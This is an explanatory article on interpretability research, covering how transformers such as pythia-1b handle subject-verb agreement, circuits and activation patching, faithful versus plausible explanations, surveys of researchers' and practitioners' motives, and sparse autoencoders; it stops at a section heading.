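# Why researchers explain the inner workings of language models during development

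## What is inside a language model and what it means to explain it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what a trained model has learned and how it turns an input into an output. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers choose its design, training text and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules it follows. Training sets millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and the model's behaviour comes from these. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

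Much of this research takes place during development, when researchers design, train, study and revise a model, rather than when others use it. They may want to know why the model made a certain prediction, which regularities of language it has picked up, or what to test and change next. Many are also curious. They might study, for example, how a model handles subject-verb agreement. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should prefer "are" to "is".

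### From words to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied the same sentence in pythia-1b, a transformer with about a billion weights. The model belongs to Pythia, a family of open models made for research. It is much smaller than commercial systems but has the same main parts.

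The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in a numbered vocabulary. The example yields five tokens, one per word. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026), which traces agreement through the smaller Pythia-70m, points out that this step ignores the internal structure of words. It does not split off a plural "-s", so "key" and "keys" are separate entries, and their numbers don't show that they are related. The model has to learn from its training text that "keys" is plural.

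Each token number selects a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in pythia-1b. This list is the token's first hidden state, meaning the numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. The hidden states then pass through 16 layers. Every layer contains eight attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others, and a feed-forward network of 8,192 neurons, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update, and the model adds both updates to what was there before:

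hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state that enters layer l, aₗ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and mₗ is the output of its neurons. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Solinsky and Pakhomov compare each token's residual stream to a river and the layers' outputs to its tributaries.

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token's position to another. At the position of "cabinet", a head computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes two lists, a key and a value, for "cabinet" and every earlier token. It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the weight on "keys" is high, the hidden state at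 "cabinet" receives a transformed copy of part of the hidden state at "keys".

A neuron can detect one pattern in a hidden state and add another to the residual stream. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that one hidden state and passes it through a curved function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

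After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at "cabinet" alone, so the plural of "keys" can affect the verb only if some head has carried it there. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector u, and the product of that vector with the final hidden state is the token's logit, or score. The model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities. The total is the same for both verbs, so it cancels when one compares them:

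log [p(are) / p(is)] = logit(are) − logit(is) = (u_are − u_is) · h₁₆

Since h₁₆ is a sum, the preference for "are" also splits into a sum, with one term for the original token and one for each component that wrote to the stream. There is a rescaling step in between, but researchers usually treat it as fixed for a given input. This split makes transformers unusually easy to analyze component by component. However, the terms show only direct contributions, and a neuron in an early layer may matter mostly because a later head reads what it wrote.

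Yao and colleagues reason that any mechanism for agreement must at least recognise and store the number of the subject, carry it to the place where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching form there. They found components for each of these steps in the trained pythia-1b. Ten neurons at the subject position respond strongly to plural nouns. One attention head in layer 13, counting from zero, carries the information to "cabinet". Eight neurons in the last two layers then influence the choice of verb, though some of them favour the wrong form. A connected set of components like this is called a circuit. The team also used activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with the corresponding activations from another. When they replaced this circuit's activations with those from the other sentence of a singular and plural pair, the model's preference moved 83% of the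 way towards the other verb.

They do not claim the circuit is the whole mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition "to" also carry information about number.

The models seem to represent singular and plural unequally, whereas a grammar book would list them as two equal values. The ten neurons in pythia-1b react to singular nouns much as they react to words that are not nouns. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the internal features that stand for "plural" from Pythia-70m, the model switched to singular verbs, while removing the "singular" features had a weaker effect. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results.

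An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that represents some property of the text. It doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Solinsky and Pakhomov cite an image-classifier neuron that reacts to both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers therefore often look for directions that span many neurons. One way to find them is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features.

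### Why this sentence is a good test

In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural, but the noun nearest the missing verb, "cabinet", is singular. A model that follows the rule "agree with the most recent noun" will therefore write "is". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this example in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* when they brought this test to neural networks. They call an intervening noun that differs in number from the subject an agreement attractor.

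A network that uses the simple rule rarely makes mistakes on ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues trained networks that saw only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and these still predicted the number of the verb correctly in about 95% of cases from Wikipedia. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning a noun that differs in number from the subject, they were wrong 40% to 46% of the time. A network that read all the words was wrong in only about 6% of those cases, but it had been trained specifically for this task. A network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard sentences.

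Those networks were LSTMs, a design that transformers have since replaced. Pythia-1b also learned only by predicting the next token. Yao and colleagues found that for 94.8% of sentence pairs like "The key/keys to the cabinet", it gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in both versions. On average, the right verb's logit is 3.48 higher, which makes that verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sentences.

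People make agreement mistakes too. In a 1991 experiment by Bock and Miller, described in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), speakers who had to continue "the key to the cabinets" often said "are". Attractors such as "cabinets" also lower the performance of language models. According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), this may mean that the models rely on more specific patterns or surface shortcuts rather than a general rule of agreement. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, always did better with plural subjects than with singular ones, whatever the attractor. That would fit with GPT-2 marking only the plural, although the evidence for such marking comes from other models.

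### Testing behaviour and looking inside

Behavioural tests look only at what a model outputs for chosen inputs. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) includes a typical example. A model passes the item only if it gives "knows" a higher probability than "know" after "The farmer near the clerks", and the reverse after "The farmers near the clerk". Such tests are quick, take little compute, and don't require access to the weights.

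These tests don't show how the model arrived at its answer. A model that always makes the verb agree with the first noun would pass both farmer sentences and the cabinet sentence. Linzen and colleagues built a contrast that catches this shortcut. After "The toys of the boy", the next verb should agree with "toys", but after "The toys that the boy", it should agree with "boy". A tester can rule out more shortcuts this way, but any finite set of sentences will fit more than one rule. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical behaviour may produce it through quite different computations.

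Researchers who explain a model's internals try to settle the matter by examining its computation. This approach also has drawbacks. Barez and colleagues list high cost, poor scaling to large models and long outputs, and the difficulty of knowing whether a mechanism researchers have found is the only one at work. In practice, explaining internals and testing behaviour depend on each other. Yao and colleagues needed a behavioural test to establish that the model had the ability they wanted to explain, and they needed it again to measure the effect of changing the activations.

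Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the model preferred "are" in a particular sentence, while a global explanation concerns the model in general, such as how it represents grammatical number. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, add an intermediate kind that covers all inputs the model assigns to one output class.

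Generalizing from one sentence to many is risky, as Solinsky and Pakhomov show. One feature that looked like "plural" when they studied "The children play" turned out to stand for plural nouns that refer to humans. Another affected the verb only when other words came between the subject and the verb. The choice of verbs can also mislead, because "is" and "are" help to form the progressive, as in "is walking", so a feature that influences them may relate to tense and aspect. The researchers concluded that they had to measure agreement over many sentences and verb pairs.

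### Plausible and faithful explanations

The explanation "The model wrote 'are' because the subject is plural" would sound right even if the model had merely memorised that plural verbs tend to follow the words "keys to the". Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it reflects how the model actually made its decision. They imagine a system whose explanation for forecasting rain is that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find this plausible, but if the forecast did rest on that belief, the designer would need to know in order to correct it.

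The same authors warn against reading too much into attention weights, which are easy to display as a coloured map over the words of a sentence. By the time a head reads a word's position, the hidden state there may contain information from neighbouring words. In their example, the vector at "movie" might come 80% from "movie" and 20% from other words. Similarly, in the cabinet sentence, some neurons at "to" carry information about grammatical number in pythia-1b, so a high weight on "to" would not show that the preposition itself matters.

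Faithfulness comes in degrees. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that no explanation may be able to meet an all-or-nothing standard, and they call for a graded one. The circuit in pythia-1b accounts for most, but not all, of the effect of the subject's number, so it would be odd to call it simply faithful or unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues note that more abstract explanations are typically easier to follow but may be less faithful to the model. For example, "the subject is plural" is far easier to grasp than a list of eighteen neurons and an attention head.

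### Definitions and labels

The literature has no agreed definition of interpretability. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) offers a deliberately broad one for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for handling text. It defines an interpretability method as "any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of the NLP system". An explanation must also communicate those insights to the people who need them in terms they understand. For example, computing a score for each input word is a method, and it becomes part of an explanation when someone plots the scores and explains how to read them. The mechanism may be the whole path from input to output, the relation between the input and a hidden state, or the working of internal components such as an attention head and the neurons that use its output.

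Work that fits this definition goes by several names. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace how the names came to overlap. NLP researchers were publishing studies of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the field's main conference gave them a track called "Interpretability and Analysis". That same year, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in a project on image models to distinguish the study of circuits from the then dominant method of highlighting important pixels. The project turned to language in 2021 and attracted newcomers, many of whom worried about catastrophic risks from AI and shared their results on blogs and forums. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods, but many later adopted the label as interest and funding grew. "Mechanistic" can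 therefore mean research that establishes causes inside a model, any research on a model's internals, the work of one community, or the entire field. Barez and colleagues use the term strictly. They require a study to engage with a model's internals and to support causal claims through interventions, which are deliberate changes to what the model computes.

### Who wants an explanation

Calderon and Reichart distinguish four perspectives on why people need interpretability. The algorithmic perspective is that of developers, who want to find out why a model fails and build a better one. The business perspective covers sound decisions, legal compliance and customer trust. From the scientific perspective, a model is a means of learning about something else. They mention a study in which researchers interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor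 for suicidal thoughts. The social perspective concerns fairness, ethics and safety. The four overlap, since a developer who removes a bias makes the model both better and fairer.

In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), Adadi and Berrada classify explanations by purpose, which may be to justify a system's decisions, to control the system, to improve it or to discover something new. The last three purposes come up most naturally while a model is in development, and justification matters more once the model's decisions affect other people.

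People outside development ask different questions from developers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the builder's question, "Is the system working as intended?", with that of someone subject to a decision, "Am I being treated fairly?" Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) distinguish inside explanations, which experts use for debugging and validation, from outside explanations, which society needs to trust or regulate a system.

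Developers can use technical answers, such as "head 7 in layer 13", that would mean nothing to a loan applicant. They also have the weights, so they can change an activation and run the sentence again. With enough computing power, they can retrain the model to check whether a finding holds across training runs. Yao and colleagues examined ten separately trained copies of a smaller Pythia model to make this kind of comparison.

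Developers can also use incomplete or provisional answers. Yao and colleagues say they built their final circuit through a series of judgement calls, including picking some neurons by hand. Solinsky and Pakhomov began with a guess about how a model might handle agreement, then found that several convenient assumptions about how to test it were false, and revised their methods each time. A bank could hardly give an applicant such a tentative reason for refusal, but a rough explanation is often useful to a researcher who can run another experiment the next day, as long as somebody tests it.

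## What researchers say they want from explanations

The classifications above, including Adadi and Berrada's four purposes, come from reasoning about why someone might want an explanation. Other researchers have asked people directly. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 138 people in the NLP community between March and June 2024. They recruited through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and 61% of respondents did not work on interpretability.

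The questions concerned "interpretability and analysis", which the team defined broadly as work that seeks a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. This includes both a study of the circuit for "The keys to the cabinet" and a purely behavioural study of the sentences on which a model gets agreement wrong. The answers therefore describe attitudes to a wider field than the study of internals.

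### Why language researchers value the work

Of the 138 people who answered, 133 considered the work important. Respondents could choose several reasons from a list. The most common reason was understanding the limitations and capabilities of models (90%), followed by explainability for users (66%), more trustworthy models (59%) and better capabilities (50%).

The gap between the first and last figures means that at least four in ten respondents wanted to know what models can and cannot do but did not tick better capabilities as a reason. Some of them may have wanted other improvements, since the list had separate boxes for computational efficiency and new architectures. Still, learning that a model tends to write "is" when a singular noun follows "keys" is a different goal from correcting that error, and more respondents chose learning what models can do than improving it.

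Mosbach and colleagues also asked how this research influences people's own work. Among respondents who work in the field, 91% said it gives them new research ideas, 77% said it changes their mental model of what language models can do, and 64% said it helps them ground explanations of their own results. Among those who don't work in the field, the figures were 60%, 65% and 59%, respectively. Only nine people reported no influence. Respondents in the field typically use its concepts, such as probing or the residual stream, "often" in their day-to-day work, compared with "sometimes" for those outside it.

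Respondents were more reserved about its effect on progress. Most agreed that NLP would have advanced more slowly over the previous five years without findings from this research, but most did not agree that the advances would have been impossible. Surprisingly, insiders rated the effect lower than outsiders did, and so did people who read a lot of interpretability papers or often use the concepts. They may know the field better, but the researchers point out that insiders also read many average papers, whereas outsiders may see mainly the famous ones. The researchers deliberately left "progress" undefined in the questionnaire, so the groups may also have understood it differently.

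Opinions also varied by subfield. Interpretability was called very important by 72% of respondents for research on bias and other effects on society, and by 63% for research on reasoning and factual knowledge. Engineering for large language models had the lowest score of the five areas, with 31% calling interpretability unimportant to it. Elsewhere, the questionnaire listed running training across different hardware and dealing with unstable training as part of this engineering. Knowing what information an attention head carries seems unlikely to help with running training across different hardware, so the low score is perhaps to be expected.

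Some respondents rejected judging the field by its impact and regarded it as worthwhile science in its own right. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." The survey doesn't show how common this attitude is, because its list of reasons didn't include curiosity, so respondents could express it only by writing it in.

PhD students made up 41% of the sample, which included only five full professors and one practitioner who was not a researcher. The team acknowledges that students have different interests and incentives from people at other career stages. People who care about interpretability may also have been more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. The number of responses is modest for the field. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two earlier surveys of NLP researchers on other subjects drew 327 and 180 valid responses.

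### What the citations add

Mosbach and colleagues studied citations as well as opinions, because researchers outside the field who use interpretability research should cite it. They collected the papers from two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, for 2018 to 2023, and added the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers joined by about 786,000 citations.

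Researchers outside interpretability do cite interpretability papers. The conference papers, whose subject areas the team knew for certain, contained 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, and only 37% of these came from other interpretability papers. Most citations also came from outside the field in the rest of the graph, where the team used a classifier to guess each paper's area. In a hand-checked set, the classifier missed more than half of the interpretability papers, but every paper it labeled as interpretability belonged there.

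Interest in interpretability varied by research area, as it did in the survey. Interpretability papers received 11.2% of the references in the conferences' track on large language models, but only 1.3% in the track on sentiment analysis, which classifies the opinions expressed in a text.

However, authors cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, and less often because they used a method or compared results. Of the 50 most cited papers from outside the field, 22 drew heavily on some interpretability work and the other 28 did not, according to automatic labels from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. This fits the respondents' view that progress would have been slower without the research but still possible.

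### What people who build applications want

The survey reached few people who make products. But for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from companies and five from universities between December 2023 and September 2024. All had experience with explanation methods for language models, and many worked on classifiers for tasks such as detecting hate speech, matching CVs to jobs or processing insurance claims.

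The team sorted the interviewees' motives by Adadi and Berrada's four purposes. Thirteen of the 15 wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs, usually to win the trust of users or clients, such as doctors who feared relying on a system that gave no reasons. The other common aim was debugging, or finding out why a model had made an unexpected decision. Improving a model's performance appears in only one entry in the table of motives.

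The table has no row for seeking explanations in order to discover something new. One data scientist did mention "knowledge extraction", but the researchers filed the answer under justification. Even so, most of these people clearly did not turn to explanation methods to make discoveries.

Eight people mentioned SHAP and seven mentioned LIME, the two most popular tools. Both estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. Applied to the cabinet sentence, they might show that the preference for "are" drops when "keys" is removed, but they would not show which components carry the plural information to "cabinet". These tools suit someone who has to explain a single decision.

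Eleven of the 15 interviewees said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Interviewees complained that they had no agreed way to judge the quality of an explanation, that clients found explanations hard to understand, and that the usual tools need too much computation for large language models. The sample is small, and the team had approached 94 experts to get it, so the proportions are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

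Earlier interviews found similar goals, with persuasion as an important addition. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, who used machine learning for purposes ranging from credit scoring to lung surgery. The practitioners had three broad goals: checking and improving a model, supporting decisions and discovering knowledge, and gaining confidence in a model or persuading others to trust it. Data scientists often had to convince colleagues at their own company that their work was worth using.

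Discovery is also on this list, but here it means using a model to learn about the thing being modeled. One interviewee had built a model of which users return to a social media service. He cared less about its accuracy than about what its internals showed about why people come back. Another wanted to learn from a model why oil pumps fail. This differs from the curiosity of NLP researchers such as Yao and colleagues, who looked into pythia-1b to learn about the model itself. In Calderon and Reichart's terms, the two interviewees come closer to the scientific perspective.

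Practitioners who work with text also have difficulties that better tools alone may not remove. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) describes a study of 18 of them at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical problems with interpretability methods, including how to formulate a question and how to investigate it with colleagues from other parts of the organisation. A follow-up with seven people suggested that even self-described experts remain "perpetual intermediates" who need regular help with the methods.

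### What researchers publish

Published papers are also evidence of which explanations people chose to produce. Calderon and Reichart searched for papers on the interpretability of language systems and found 14,676. They used a large language model to discard the irrelevant ones and label the remaining 2,009 by field and method, based on their titles and abstracts. One of the two researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the labels.

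Explanations of internal components, such as neurons, attention heads and circuits, are about five times as common in NLP papers as in papers from other fields. The gap persists among papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, where mechanistic interpretability accounted for 15.2% in NLP and 2.6% in other fields. Even in NLP, only a minority of papers explain internal components, while about two-thirds explain how inputs relate to outputs.

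Other fields seem to choose methods that fit their questions. Healthcare papers favour explanations of single predictions, which matter to a patient or therapist, while three-quarters of neuroscience papers explain a model in general. The neuroscience papers also show that outsiders will look inside a model when they have a reason to. In 64% of them, researchers used probing, which involves training a small classifier or similar tool on a model's hidden states, to compare the model's representations with brain activity.

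Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who do not develop models care less about internals. They treat NLP papers as the work of developers and papers from other fields as the work of non-developers, which they admit is only roughly true. Another explanation they offer is that people outside NLP choose methods with convenient software. SHAP and LIME come in well-documented packages, and anyone can ask a chatbot to explain its answer. Nearly half of the papers outside NLP that used large language models relied on explanations the models wrote themselves, although researchers dispute whether these are faithful. Counting papers can't establish whether people outside NLP study internals less because they aren't interested or because they have no easy way to do it.

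### A newer survey

The most recent survey covers explainable AI in general. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of the 43 people who replied, nine had used only models simple enough to understand directly. The main results concern the other 34, about 70% of whom worked in academia.

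Their main goals were to understand patterns in data (58.8%), enhance trust (58.8%) and debug or improve a model (52.9%). Only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations. By contrast, a very large proportion of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed named compliance as a main reason, but many of them worked in banks and hospitals.

Feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, were again the most popular, at 70.6%. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, far too few to show what people who study internals want. However, when the same team had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences, it labelled 19% as primarily about mechanistic interpretability.

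Of the respondents, 76.5% said that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. In the study by Dhaini and colleagues, 11 of 15 interviewees were dissatisfied, but they were asked a different question. A method can help a great deal and still be insufficient, for example if it finds some of a model's errors but gives a client no reason to trust the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had good experiences may have been more willing to take part.

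### Why the answers differ

Researchers' disagreement about what they want from explanations probably depends more on what they are trying to do with a model than on whether they work in a university or a company. The academics Dhaini and colleagues interviewed gave much the same motives as the people from industry, but several of these academics were building systems to detect depression, hate speech or misinformation, so they also had users to convince. Mosbach and colleagues' respondents more often studied language models themselves. For them, a finding about how a model handles plurals could be useful because it suggested the next experiment.

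This leads to the choice of methods, which also affects the interviewees' answers. Someone who has only used SHAP will judge explanation by what SHAP can do. The low satisfaction in the interviews is therefore evidence about word-importance scores in working classifiers. It would be a mistake to apply it to circuits or sparse autoencoders, which hardly any interviewees mentioned.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues report answers under four goals: patterns in datasets, trust, debugging and improvement, and compliance. None of these is understanding a model for its own sake, although the team accepts elsewhere that understanding "may itself be the goal" and mainly criticizes methods claimed to be useful to someone. Two surveys in a row did not offer curiosity as an answer, and the interview study had a category for discovery, but it was empty.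 The evidence on this motive is poor, so its absence from the tables does not show that it is rare.

Mosbach and colleagues may also have missed some researchers motivated by safety, because they built their citation graph from two NLP conferences and recruited respondents largely through NLP channels. According to Barez and colleagues, concern about AI safety motivates many studies in mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it wants to solve problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) turns out well. The team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and now measures progress on practical test tasks.

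### Stated motives and actual choices

People's stated goals do not always explain what they do. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents why they had chosen a method, 52.9% said that it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% said that it was popular. Only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and most of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. These habits conflict with the goal of debugging models, which more than half of the respondents had named, because debugging requires knowing whether an explanation is faithful.

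Researchers may also tailor their stated motives to their audience. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes that the field judge its work by the actions it makes possible, and advises researchers to name a specific problem they eventually aim to solve. If reviewers adopted this standard, a scientist who was only curious about how a model gets from "keys" to "are" would have good reason to mention debugging in the introduction. The anonymous remarks in the survey by Mosbach and colleagues are valuable because their writers had nothing to gain by sounding practical.

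Long interviews with researchers who study model internals could bring out their motives better than a checkbox survey. Northeastern University's *Exempt Study Participant Information Sheet* (2025) invites researchers who work with mechanistic interpretability to an interview study, with questions about their projects, what they use the techniques for and where they run into trouble.

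## Exploring a model to find hypotheses

Most of the interpretability researchers surveyed by Mosbach and colleagues said that the field gives them new research ideas. Researchers can find such ideas by looking at a model's activations without a fixed question. For example, they might notice that a neuron is active on both "keys" and "children" and form the untested hypothesis that it responds to plural nouns.

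To turn the guess into a testable claim, the researcher first runs many texts through the model and collects those that activate the neuron most strongly. The researcher then describes what these texts have in common, for example "plural nouns". If the description is right, the neuron should respond to new cases such as "geese" and "committees" but not to "goose" or "committee". Finally, the researcher looks for examples that would prove the description wrong. If the neuron also responds to "several" and "dozen", it may have more to do with quantity than with grammar. Solinsky and Pakhomov narrowed the description of their "plural" feature in this way. A failed description often suggests a better one, which the researcher then tests in the same way.

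### Early exploration

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presented a visual tool for people who design or train networks. It displays the hidden states of LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and update their hidden state after each word. After discussions with deep learning experts, the team aimed to help users form a hypothesis about what the hidden states capture, refine or reject it, and compare models and datasets.

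The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold. The tool finds the units, or individual numbers in the hidden state, that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It searches the dataset for other stretches of text where many of the same units are above the threshold, and displays the 50 best matches. To study agreement, a researcher could select "keys to the cabinet" and see whether the matches are other plural subjects whose verbs have not yet appeared.

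In one experiment, Strobelt and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next word in a standard collection of annotated text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches were noun phrases, though they started with different words. When they selected a stretch beginning with "has invited", the matches were verb phrases. This suggested that the model had learned to distinguish the two types of phrase, although it was trained only to predict words. The researchers stress that the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis. To check it separately, they computed the active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated dataset, and found that the two types formed distinct groups.

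Strobelt and colleagues had also tried starting from an overview of all the hidden states, but on large datasets this revealed few interpretable patterns. LSTMVis users therefore have to start by choosing a phrase, which requires already having some idea of what might be interesting. The team also found that single units in text models rarely had a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas.

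A well-known exception came a year later, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a type of LSTM to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They then trained a classifier to predict from the LSTM's hidden states whether a review was positive or negative, and noticed that the classifier relied mostly on one unit. This "sentiment neuron" tracked the tone of a review as the network processed it. By fixing the unit's value, the researchers could make the network generate positive or negative reviews. They had started with a question about sentiment, but had not expected to find a single unit that tracked it.

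### Sparse autoencoders

Units with such a clear meaning seemed rare in transformers, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe a common version. Let x be an activation that consists of D numbers, such as the 2,048 in a hidden state of pythia-1b. The autoencoder turns it into a list z of M feature activations, where M can be larger than D, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

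z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In the first line, the encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, applying an offset before and after. TopK keeps the K largest results and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. In the second line, the decoder multiplies each feature activation by that feature's direction, which is one column of W_dec, and adds the results. At the word "keys", for example, the few active features might stand for plural nouns, small household objects and the subject of a sentence.

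Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² as small as possible. Another version drops TopK and adds a penalty to the loss instead:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The last term is λ times the sum of the sizes of the feature activations, so a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. Both versions assume that a large collection of text contains a huge number of concepts, but any one passage contains only a few.

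Neither loss measures whether people can understand the features. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training would succeed just as well with unreadable ones. Researchers therefore have to find out after training what each feature represents. An SAE can have millions of features, so the open-source pipeline described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to label them. In the basic procedure, a language model receives texts on which a feature is highly active and texts on which it is not, and names the concept that only the first group shares. To score the label, a language model then marks which texts in a set contain that concept, and the researchers compare its answers with the feature's actual activations.

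A good score does not prove that the label is right. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who pioneered the method on GPT-2's neurons in 2023 warned that it can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that tends to occur with it. For example, if every plural noun in the test texts refers to people, the labels "plural noun" and "group of people" will score equally well.

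Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, try to reduce such mistakes by automating more of the cycle. Their system, InterpAgent, proposes several descriptions of a feature. For each one, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, runs them through the model, and scores the description on seven measures. It then revises the descriptions where they scored worst. One feature was originally labeled as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but after the tests the agent concluded that it responds to informal French phrasing. For another feature, the agent never settled on one description, because "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" both remained plausible. The system reports such features as having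 several meanings.

The overall results are harder to judge. A revised description ranked best for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, and for 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revised descriptions were compared with each original. With four revisions, a revised one would rank best 80% of the time by chance if all five descriptions were equally good. The agent also wrote the revisions with the seven measures in view, which gave them an advantage. The French case is better evidence that testing helps, because there the revised descriptions contain something specific that the original lacked.

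InterpAgent can also search for features. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, the system runs Spanish and other texts through the model and looks for features that are much more active on the Spanish texts. A language model then screens the candidates, and only 0.2% to 4% remain.

### Known and unknown concepts

By 2025, several studies had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at practical tasks. Peng and colleagues argue that these studies tested the wrong use. In their view, SAEs may be a poor choice for working with concepts researchers can already name, but they are very good for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

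In the first of two large evaluations, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks in which a classifier has to detect a concept, for example whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B and another on the features of an SAE for the same model. The classifier trained on SAE features did no better, even when the team made the training data scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

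The second evaluation, AxBench by Wu and colleagues, starts from a list of 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including a classifier trained on the hidden states and a prompt to a language model, detected these concepts in text better than the SAE did. AxBench also tests steering, which means making a model write about a chosen concept. For example, a model might have to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering "where should I visit today?" The SAE method increased the activation of the feature that best predicted the concept. Asking the model to mention the concept worked better, and so did fine-tuning (further training) on suitable examples.

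Peng and colleagues don't find this surprising. The SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original hidden state, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage. Prompting also works well for steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. A researcher who wants to know whether the hidden state at "cabinet" contains the grammatical number of "keys" should therefore train a probe. But that probe will never reveal that the model also tracks whether the keys belong to someone. An SAE might, because researchers don't choose its features in advance.

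The positive examples in the paper fit this pattern. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Using a close relative of an SAE, they found a feature for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, that was active before the model began that line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, which they confirmed with interventions. When the model added 36 and 59, they found one feature for adding numbers near 40 and 50 and another for a last digit of 5, which few people would have guessed.

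Peng and colleagues argue that errors also matter less in exploration. A feature that misses some examples of its concept directly harms a classifier, but a researcher who only uses the feature to get an idea can test that idea separately. This is a good argument about false ideas, but it doesn't help with concepts the SAE never learned, since nobody will know they are missing.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider work on known concepts more important, and they mention newer studies in which SAEs do better at it. They do not intend their distinction as a fixed rule about what SAEs can do.

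### Hypotheses about a model and about a dataset

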